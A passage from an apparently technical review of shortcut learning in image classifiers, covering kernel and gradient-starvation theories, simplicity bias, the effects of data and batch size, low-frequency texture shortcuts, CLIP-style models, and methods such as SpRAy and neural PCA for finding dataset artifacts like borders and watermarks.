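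Another result counts against the apparent explanation that easy features crowd out a better one. When the easy features had only two bits each, and so were easiest, the models could use a reliable feature of up to 12 bits. If availability alone explained the difficulty, the easiest features should have done the most harm. Longer easy features also add more irrelevant bits to search through, which may explain much of the difficulty.

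### The kernel argument

Experiments like these show that availability matters, but they don't explain why nonlinear networks are prone to the bias. Hermann and colleagues offer an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how much a small training step on example $x'$ changes the network's output for example $x$. In an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, so researchers can calculate what the network will learn.

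The calculation splits the network's output into eigenfunctions, which are patterns across the examples that training fits independently. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets how fast training fits it. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower pattern still has 90% of its initial error when the faster one has 37%.

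Hermann and colleagues use the eigenfunctions to ask how much the learned function would change if one feature's amplification changed slightly. They call this the sensitivity $\zeta_i$ to feature $i$. In a two-layer linear network, the sensitivities to both features are always equal, whatever their amplifications. In a two-layer ReLU network they differ. Let $p_i = a_i\mu_i$ be the product of feature $i$'s amplification $a_i$ and its $\mu_i$, which rises with predictivity as before. The difference is then

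$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670\,(p_1 p_2)^8}{(p_1^2 + p_2^2)^9}\,\big(p_1^2 - p_2^2\big).$$

Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $p$. If the features are equally predictive, this is the more available one. Otherwise, enough amplification can make up for low predictivity. A core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has $\mu = 1.28$, and a shortcut with the border's 0.625 has $\mu = 0.32$, so the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about four times as high. This takes about 16 times as many pixels of the same strength, because the length of a list of equal numbers grows with the square root of how many there are.

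Only the sign of this formula is a useful guide, because the difference in sensitivity shrinks towards zero when one product is far larger than the other, even though one feature then dominates completely. The formula also concerns a ninth derivative, because the first eight are the same for both features. To derive it, Hermann and colleagues approximated the ReLU kernel with a simpler function and assumed that examples within a class vary little. Li and colleagues object more broadly that a network's features cannot change under a fixed kernel, whereas real networks develop new ones as they learn.

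### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider the assumption of little variation risky, because images in real datasets are widely scattered. They analyse a linear network trained on data that form several clusters, such as waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land and so on. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and has mean $\mu_k$, now a point in the input space. Let $\bar\sigma^2$ be the average variance within the clusters. If the cluster means lie at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue and the final weight for the direction of cluster $k$ are

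$$\lambda_k = \bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their directions faster. If a shortcut agrees with the label in most training images, it works in the largest clusters. The second formula implies that these clusters' directions also keep more influence after training if the clusters are spread out. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label for 95% of the images in each of two equally common classes. Each cluster where it agrees then has a share of 0.475, and each cluster where it disagrees has a share of 0.025. With means of length 1 and a variance of 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of about 13. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, so the imbalance almost disappears.

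These final weights give the best linear fit to the training data. Hermann and colleagues compare models with such a fit, so by their measure this network would have no shortcut bias. Their account therefore describes a different problem, in which a network uses the shortcut more than the training data justify. Here the training data do justify using the shortcut, and the harm appears only on images from other sources.

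Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in a real network. They write a feature as a list $g$ of labels, one per image, and compute

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of images and $\|K\|_F$ is its overall size. A high value means that $g$ lines up with the eigenfunctions that the network learns fastest. For handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

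The evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds, the shortcut labels were more available than the true labels by an average of 0.015 over five runs with the usual classification loss, but the standard deviation was 0.045. With squared error, the difference was 0.018 and the standard deviation 0.008. Lim and colleagues had also chosen the shortcut labels based on trained networks' predictions, so it is less surprising that these labels were easy for the networks to learn.

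Another of their results shows that availability depends on the network's earlier training as well as on the image. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on the colour. One pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many pictures of cats and dogs, relied more on the animals themselves, and for this network the true labels had higher availability than the colour.

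### Large margins as a cause

A competing explanation concerns the loss function. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with 300 inputs. One input matched the label perfectly. Another matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the remaining 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the large input matched the label only 10% of the time. It could have scored 100% by using the perfect input alone.

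When a model gives each example a single score, the margin is that score multiplied by the label. The logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so on data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. An input that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. The shortcut is wrong on some examples, but with enough noise inputs, the model can memorise those with little weight. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut then has more influence than the perfect feature if it is large enough and wrong in fewer than a tenth of the examples.

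Lim and colleagues reply that this cannot be the only cause. They add a penalty to the loss, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|f(x)|^2$, that discourages large scores and thus large margins. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the relative weights of a linear network approach those of one trained with squared error, which they show can still depend on shortcuts.

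An older experiment in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) also supports them. It used two copies of a set of images, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. The experimenters then duplicated the images where the feature agreed. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, because it already requires a margin of at least 1 on every example. Even so, networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the spurious feature.

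The results are compatible because they concern different data. Puli and colleagues also prove that if a linear model has fewer inputs than examples and gives every training example exactly the same margin, it uses only the perfect feature. Equal margins are possible in their data because the perfect feature equals the label exactly. In the scattered clusters of Lim and colleagues, no direction equals the label exactly, so equal margins are impossible. Photographs are closer to these clusters, since a bicycle's wheels may identify it every time but look different in every picture.

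### Borders and puzzle cuts

None of these studies measured the availability of the mountain-bike border or the puzzle cuts, so applying their results to ImageNet is an inference. The border has most of the properties that made features available in the experiments. It covers many pixels, from 892 when it is one pixel wide to 8,560 when it is ten pixels wide. Its colour hardly varies, and it always lies along the edge of the image.

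Other properties make the border less likely to become a shortcut. Only some mountain-bike photographs have one, and Wolff and Wolff found that partial presence makes a feature less attractive. Lim and colleagues assume that the shortcut is present in most of the data, which is not true here, but their eigenvalue also grows with the squared length of the cluster mean, so a large artifact could compensate for a small share of images. Random cropping during training, where developers use it, would move the border or cut it off. The border's shade may also matter, because developers usually subtract the dataset's average colour from each image. This would leave a mid-grey border with values close to zero instead of the 1 in the worked example, and the network might then respond mainly to the border's straight inner edge or lack of texture.

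Puzzle cuts are thin lines whose positions can vary with the size and arrangement of the pieces, which should make them less available than a border with the same number of pixels. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some*, measured how faint a pattern ResNet-18 could detect in noise. The network was about half as sensitive when the pattern could appear in any of 16 positions as when its position was fixed. But an ideal detector also loses sensitivity when the pattern can appear in more positions, and the network came close to that ideal.

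The cuts have two advantages that may outweigh this. First, they repeat across the whole picture. Reith and Wandell found that ResNet-18's sensitivity to repetitive textures was on average about 18% lower than an ideal detector's, while its sensitivity to complex irregular textures was only about a third of the ideal. Second, the cuts are far more predictive than a border, since they appear on most pictures of jigsaw puzzles and few pictures of anything else. A network could therefore rely on them heavily even if they were not especially easy to extract.

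One could test this by retraining a network with borders on the same mountain-bike photographs, but varying each border's width, shade and position at random. Borders would still predict the class equally well, so any drop in the network's response to an inserted border would be due to availability.

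## How the training process strengthens or weakens a shortcut

The influence of an easy-to-use feature grows or shrinks over many weight updates, and the feature does not automatically end up controlling the network's output. How much influence it ends up with could depend on the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), the network's design, the amount of data or the labels.

### Gradient starvation

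With the logistic loss, an image with margin $m$ changes the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

An image that the network already classifies confidently therefore has hardly any further effect. In the earlier example, where a border appears on a quarter of class A images, every image starts with a margin of 0 and a factor of 0.5. After one step of size 1, the images with a border have a margin of 5.5 and a factor of 0.004, while those without one have a margin of 0.5 and a factor of 0.38.

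Gradient starvation is the result of this drop. It happens in four steps:

1. The network learns the artifact quickly, because the artifact is highly available.
2. Images with the artifact soon get large margins and a loss close to zero.
3. Their effect on all the weights shrinks, including the weights that respond to the object.
4. From then on, the network learns about the object almost entirely from images without the artifact.

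In the border example, the network still learns about the object from the three quarters of class A images that have no border. If every class A image had a border, the network would learn almost nothing more from that class. No training image penalizes reliance on the border in either case, because no class B image has one.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a class in which one feature appears in every image and slows the learning of another that appears in only some. By this reasoning, the grey border should be the starved feature, since only some mountain-bike photographs have it. The border can starve the bicycle only if its availability makes up for its rarity, and then only in the photographs that have the border.

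In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line was enough, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, another optimiser, a different network design and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

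Their theory shows that, in a simplified case where the output is a linear function of the weights, strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to the other. As Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, this result describes the network at the end of training and does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking along the way.

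### Simplicity bias

A related explanation is that training favours simple features over complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to use it. A feature is simplest if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in five or seven bands, which take several thresholds to separate.

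Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on data containing one simple feature and several complex ones relied on the simple feature alone. Shuffling its values across the test examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features made no difference. Adding more complex features to the data did not reduce this reliance.

According to Şirin and colleagues, the proof of this result depends on one term in the gradient, the product of the label and the feature's value. For the simple feature, this product is the same in every example, so all the examples move its weight in the same direction. For a banded feature, the product can be 1, −1 or 0, so the examples' effects on its weight partly cancel. The average of this product over the examples also determined the weights after one step in the border example.

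These demonstrations used artificial data, where the features are easy to identify. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which feature a network uses when several predict the label equally well, in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* In their training images of simple shapes, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them gave the correct label. In the test images, these features no longer changed together. A fully connected network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three designs favoured ethnicity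 over gender and gender over age. The network's design thus affected the strength of the bias, but all three designs favoured the same cue most.

### How much of the parameter space simple cues fill

Scimeca and colleagues explain this order by counting solutions. Imagine choosing all of a network's weights at random. According to a bound from earlier work, the probability that the resulting network computes a particular function $f$ satisfies roughly

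$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ estimates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions are therefore much more common among the possible settings of the weights, and a search is more likely to end at one.

A cue's complexity can be estimated by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that learns it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order in which ResNet20 used the cues.

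They also took networks that relied on one cue, shifted the weights by random amounts and resumed training on the images where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while the others switched to colour more often as the shifts grew. Networks that had used shape kept using it after larger shifts than those that had used size, even though networks prefer size to shape, so the number of solutions for each cue only roughly matches the preferences.

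If training favours simple solutions because there are more of them, the bias should not depend on gradients. In support, Şirin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chiang and colleagues, in which optimisers that did not use gradients also favoured simple solutions. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the simple solution filled about a million times as much of the parameter space as the complex one. Gradient starvation cannot explain why optimisers without gradients show the bias, although it may well add to the bias in ordinary training.

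The bias depends somewhat on the network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which the bias began to disappear in deep networks with S-shaped units and very large initial weights. Developers rarely use such settings, and networks built from ReLU units do not lose the bias in this way.

### A proof that a shortcut can suppress the true rule

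*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition between two features throughout training. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all $1$ or $-1$. The label is $1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match (the XOR rule). The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the rest are noise.

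The shortcut predicts the label by itself, but a network that doesn't use it has to combine the first two numbers, because neither predicts the label alone. The proof uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random batch of examples.

At first the weights for both features grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut gets a much larger head start. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, their gradients shrink and the XOR feature's weights almost stop growing. This is gradient starvation again, here proved for the full training process. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it does not. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

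The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, so examples that contradict the shortcut must be extremely rare. It also requires very large batches and small initial weights. To see why rarity matters, let $\bar\gamma$ be the average margin that the shortcut produces and $\eta$ the step size. In the later part of training, the shortcut's weight $w$ changes at each step by approximately

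$$\eta\, w\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right).$$

Growth stops when the bracket reaches zero, at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This is 4.6 if the shortcut is wrong for 1% of examples and 2.2 if it is wrong for 10%. In a simplified model with a single neuron, the XOR feature then grows at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is 0.09 at 1% and 0.40 at 10%. The feature eventually overtakes the shortcut in both cases, but this takes more than four times as long at 1%.

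In simulations of the full network with $d = 100$, the XOR feature stayed suppressed when the shortcut was wrong for 10% of examples. When the shortcut was wrong more often, several neurons began to learn the XOR feature after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the trained network contained both features.

Unlike this shortcut, the grey border is unreliable in only one way, which is that many mountain bikes lack it. The network therefore has to learn about bicycles too. But few if any other images have a border, so training does little to discourage the network from treating one as evidence for "mountain bike". The simulations with a larger $\lambda$ are probably the closer comparison, and they suggest that a network can recognise bicycles well and still respond to the border.

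### More data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts: the model, and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. For $N$ images, the cost that separates one model from another is

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. A shortcut has a low $L$ and a core feature usually has a lower $D$. The core feature gives the shorter total once

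$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{core}}}.$$

Suppose the core feature is always right but takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, encoding each label with it takes 0.47 bits, so the core feature gives the shorter total description after about 10,700 images. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 62,000 images.

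More data can also do harm, because a large enough dataset leads the network to learn a complicated artifact if it predicts the label better than the core feature. Marty and colleagues tested both cases by training a network to sort handwritten digits into small and large numbers. Colour was the simple shortcut, and the more complex one was a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of random patterns that the network had to memorise.

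With more training images, networks switched from using colour to using the shape of the digit. In the watermark experiment, their use of shape peaked at a medium-sized dataset, and with more images they switched to the watermarks. When the set of patterns was larger, this switch took more images. Across all settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

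The agreement is impressive, but it partly follows from how the researchers measure simplicity. To estimate a feature's description length, they train networks on that feature alone and add up the extra errors the networks make before learning it. A "simple" feature is therefore one that such networks learn from few examples. The theory then predicts when the same kind of network will rely on that feature rather than another. This is a real prediction, but a narrower one than a general measure of simplicity would allow. Marty and colleagues also assume that each candidate model uses only one kind of feature, but their networks switched gradually from one kind to the other and used both for a while.

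The source of the images matters more to the border shortcut than their number. Ten times as many photographs from the same sources would include ten times as many borders, and almost all of them would still be on mountain bikes.

### Batch size

Li and colleagues leave ease of learning out of their formal definition of a shortcut but consider it in their analysis of training. They treat each training image as a player in a game. An image's strategy is to push the weights towards either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread.

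They prove that all the images end up reinforcing the shortcut if each update uses the whole dataset, but the core feature if each update uses a small random batch. This is because a few images that push towards the core feature sometimes land in the same batch by chance and reinforce each other, which cannot happen when every update averages over all the images.

This depends on the strong assumptions that the two parts of the network already exist and are separate, and that each image follows one of two fixed strategies. The proof also divides an "effective" number of images into batches instead of the images themselves, which Li and colleagues acknowledge does not correspond exactly to real training.

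Li and colleagues trained models on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Test accuracy was 97.10% when each update used the full dataset and 98.06% with batches of 128. The test images had the same link between colour and label, so these figures are weak evidence of how much each model relied on colour. If every error fell on the 10% of images with a misleading colour, accuracy on those images would be 71% and 81%. If the errors were spread evenly, there would be no difference in reliance. Li and colleagues also report that smaller batches reduced shortcut bias by their own measure, but that measure includes mistakes unrelated to the shortcut.

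The number of updates is another possible explanation. One pass through 60,000 images gives one update if the batch is the full dataset and 469 if each batch has 128 images. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model, extra updates alone are enough for the true rule to catch up with the shortcut.

### Low frequencies in photographs of texture

Şirin and colleagues looked for a shortcut already present in ordinary photographs. They split each image into frequency components, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to fine detail. Then they removed some components, trained new networks on what was left and compared their accuracy.

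Networks classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which reflect effects such as shading and the camera used. Removing these frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The improvement reached 40 points on test images with artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, but was only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, where shape matters more.

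This shortcut lowers accuracy even on test images from the same source as the training images, whereas a border or watermark usually raises it. The networks relied on easy features even though other features, in this case the fine detail, predicted the label better. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial datasets.

The optimiser made little difference. On photographs of ground, removing the four lowest components raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 69.0% to 76.8% with SGD. With Adam, another common optimiser, removing the three lowest raised it from 69.7% to 76.5%. Accuracy improved in all six settings with each optimiser. Across four network designs and three datasets, removing components helped in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were two vision transformers trained on fabrics, which seem to depend more strongly on low frequencies.

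Şirin and colleagues attribute the problem to gradient starvation, but their results have another possible explanation. After each removal, they rescaled the images using the new average and spread of the pixel values. Low frequencies hold most of an image's contrast, so removing them and rescaling would amplify the fine detail. The networks may have improved because of this amplification rather than the loss of a competing feature. Amplifying the detail without removing the low frequencies would help distinguish the two explanations.

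### An experiment to separate the accounts

All these accounts expect a network to learn a simple shortcut early. They differ on what happens next:

| Change in training | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Marty and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches, same number of updates | No prediction, as the proof needs large batches | No effect | Weaker shortcut |
| More images from the same sources | No help if counterexamples are extremely rare | Weaker if the shortcut is simple, stronger if it is complex and predicts better | No direct prediction |
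| More images that contradict the shortcut | Weaker shortcut | Weaker shortcut | No direct prediction |
| Training continues after the network learns the core feature | Shortcut remains | Shortcut disappears if it adds no information | Depends on batch size |

The theorems about batches could both be correct, even though LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD favours the shortcut and Li and colleagues prove that it favours the core feature. The batches in the XOR proof are so large that little randomness remains, so SGD there is closer to training on the whole dataset.

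A direct test would add an artificial border to a known share of the images in one class and a much smaller share in the others. Researchers would then vary the batch size, the number of images and the share of counterexamples independently, keeping the number of updates the same in every run. They would also have to control the step size, since larger steps make training noisier, much as smaller batches do. Throughout training, they would insert the border into images of other classes and record how much it raises the score for the class it was linked to. They would need this measurement as well as accuracy because a network that has learned the object could classify images correctly and still respond to the border.

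### Models trained without class labels

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested whether training without labels reduces reliance on shortcuts, using three pretrained models. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to produce similar activations for two altered crops of the same image. To see why a model treated two images as similar, the researchers divided the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image.

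For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's score depended partly on the ImageNet catalogue's text watermark in the bottom left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. For pictures of people holding fish, all three models relied on the people and hardly at all on the fish.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, once for eight kinds of truck and once for sixteen kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers with the logo on every image, and the fish classifiers on images that included people, after balancing the classes. Accuracy in per cent was:

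| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points to the logo, while CLIP lost 4.5. The smaller loss is consistent with the small effect that Anders and colleagues found when they inserted this watermark.

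Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the learning method contributes more to these effects than the data does. Text in a picture helps to match it with its caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops. The different results for the same truck pictures support this explanation, but CLIP also learned from different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

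Pretraining determined the logo's availability by making text easy to use. The labelled ImageNet photographs determined its predictivity, and the classifier learned from them to connect the logo with garbage trucks.

PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, treated chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of writing on the scans. All the COVID-19 scans came from one mixed collection, along with some of the scans without COVID-19. The other scans without COVID-19 came from a hospital archive. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP scored 88.6% overall. It got every archive scan right but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the mixed collection's scans without the disease. The test set had only 25 such scans, so the 40% figure is imprecise.

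Newer models differ in the same way. Şirin and colleagues tested frozen models with a simple classifier on top, using the photographs of ground. Removing low frequencies improved DINOv2, which learns from images alone, by up to 1.5 points on ordinary test images and 4 points on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 gained much more, so pretraining had already reduced the problem in DINOv2. DINOv3, a successor with about ten times as many weights as the DINOv2 model tested, did not improve, which suggests that it relied little on the shortcut.

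CLIP's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the same low-frequency components. They take this as a sign of a strong bias towards low frequencies. The result does not meet their definition of a shortcut, which requires accuracy to improve after removal. The fall may also be partly due to unfamiliar input, because CLIP had never been trained on images without low frequencies.

The models for tissue samples showed a similar split. Hibou-L, trained on images alone, stayed at about 90% accuracy when the lowest frequencies were removed. CONCH, trained on images with text, fell sharply from 82%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch, with less than a tenth as many parameters as either model, improved from 84% to 88%.

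## Finding artifacts that nobody has named

Insertion tests and concept activation vectors only work for patterns that somebody already suspects, and nobody had suspected the mountain-bike border. Attribution maps can show unsuspected patterns, but a person who looks through hundreds of them for one class can easily miss a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the padding on aeroplane pictures this way, then found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few examples of each.

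### From a class score to a heatmap

SpRAy usually takes its maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards from layer to layer. If neuron $j$ has the share $R_j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to it (normally its activation times the connecting weight), then neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

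The shares in every layer therefore add up to the same total, but individual shares can be large and of opposite sign. If a neuron with a share of 10 has two inputs that contributed 3 and −1, the inputs receive 15 and −5. In the middle layers, Anders and colleagues used a variant that gives positive weights more influence. If positive contributions count double, for example, the shares become 12 and −2.

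### Sorting the heatmaps

SpRAy analyses one class at a time:

1. Compute an attribution map for each image of the class, and shrink the maps to a common size.
2. Link each map $h_i$ to the maps most similar to it. One common choice for the strength of a link is $s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance. All other pairs get 0.
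3. Put the link strengths in a matrix $S$ and each map's total link strength in a diagonal matrix $D$. Compute the eigenvectors of $L = I - D^{-1}S$ that have the smallest eigenvalues.
4. Use each image's entries in these eigenvectors as its new coordinates, and cluster the images with a standard algorithm.
5. Look at examples from the clusters that stand apart.

To see why the third step helps, suppose the maps form two groups with no links between them. A vector $v$ with a 1 for every map in one group and a 0 for every map in the other satisfies $Lv = 0$. Each separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero, and the eigenvectors record which map belongs to which group. If a few weak links join the groups, the eigenvalues rise slightly above zero, so the position of a jump in the sorted eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are.

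The Fisher vector classifier's maps for the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC formed four clusters. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. The other two contained the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The tag presumably produced two clusters because its position on the resized map depends on the shape of the photograph.

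Lapuschkin and colleagues read the jumps in the eigenvalues by eye, which is feasible for 20 classes but not for 1,000. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score for ranking the classes. For a clustering with cluster means $\mu_k$ and overall mean $\mu$, they compute

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top,$$

where $x_i$ are the coordinates from step 4. The first matrix describes how far apart the clusters lie and the second how widely each one is spread. Separability is high if there are directions $w$ in which the ratio $w^\top S^{(b)} w \,/\, w^\top S^{(w)} w$ is large. The class's score, $\tau$, is its average separability over several clusterings.

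The researchers first tried this on the coloured digits, where they knew the artifact. The score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. The networks for all of these digits except 1 relied heavily on the colour. The network for 1 still classified more than half of the coloured test images correctly. The score clearly missed the shortcut in the network for 8, which tended to output "8" when the colour was present even though $\tau$ was close to zero. An insertion test would have caught this shortcut, but only because the researchers knew which colour to insert.

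### The ranking of ImageNet classes

On ImageNet, "laptop" ranked first because a large cluster consisted of near copies of one picture, the digitally rendered lid. Anders and colleagues checked the ranking by looking for likely artifacts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A higher $\tau$ was a strong sign of an artifact within the top 20, but in the other two groups the order of the classes was almost unrelated to whether they had one.

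Artifacts turned up sporadically among the random and low-scoring classes, so a low score does not show that a class is free of them. This is expected because SpRAy detects differences within a class. If every photograph of a mountain bike had the border, all the maps would show it and there would be no separate group to find.

The check is also of limited help in deciding how far down the list to search. Anders and colleagues report the area under the curve for each group, which describes only the order of the classes inside that group. The fraction of classes that have an artifact at each level of $\tau$ would be more useful.

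### Which layer to search

The propagation can stop at an intermediate layer before it reaches the pixels, and SpRAy can cluster the shares at that layer. Anders and colleagues tried this at several depths of VGG-16, with between 2 and 32 clusters. They left out each cluster in turn and recomputed the score to find which one contributed most to $\tau$.

"Laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input layer, where the most distinctive clusters were the lids and the photographs with the grey border and watermark. "Swimming trunks" separated best at layer 4, where the bare torsos were only the third most distinctive cluster. Checking only the top cluster would have missed the torsos, but deleting every distinctive cluster would also have removed good pictures of trunks. SpRAy only proposes candidates, so someone who knows what the label means has to judge them.

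The border stays in place, so maps that highlight it resemble each other pixel by pixel. Only a deeper layer is likely to represent torsos similarly each time. Anders and colleagues suggest that, in general, the best layer is deeper for more complex artifacts. Three classes are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are enough reason to search more than one layer.

### Neural PCA

A distinctive cluster of heatmaps does not show that the artifact alone would mislead the network. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched for spurious features that would, calling a feature harmful if it is enough to make a network predict the class when the object is absent. For example, many ImageNet photographs of hummingbirds include a red feeder, and networks also label a feeder without a bird "hummingbird". A harmful feature can also make networks mistake one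 class for another. Jets of water appear in more "fireboat" than "fountain" images, so networks label many fountains "fireboat".

Their method uses the activations $\phi(x)$ in the layer before the class scores, of which their ResNet50 has 2,048. Multiplying each activation by its weight for class $k$ gives a list $\psi_k(x)$ whose entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The researchers compute this list for every training image of the class and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which the lists vary most. The contribution of component $l$ to the score is

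$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\; v_l\rangle,$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The whole score is then

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}.$$

If $\alpha_2 = 3$, component 2 adds 3 more points to the image's score for this class than it adds for the class's average image. The spectral signature test for planted triggers also uses the direction of greatest variance within a class, but it uses only that direction and does not measure how much it adds to the score.

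To see what a component responds to, the researchers start with a plain grey image and change its pixels, within a limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. With an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they use one trained to withstand adversarial distortions, which tends to produce a recognisable image.

They generated such pictures for the 128 components with the most variance in each class and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher then looked at each of the ten, together with the five training images where the component was strongest and heatmaps for all six pictures. The researcher marked a component as spurious if three conditions held:

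- The generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object.
- The five training images consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps lay mostly off the object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and identified 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed the ones the two disagreed about, leaving 322 in 230 classes.

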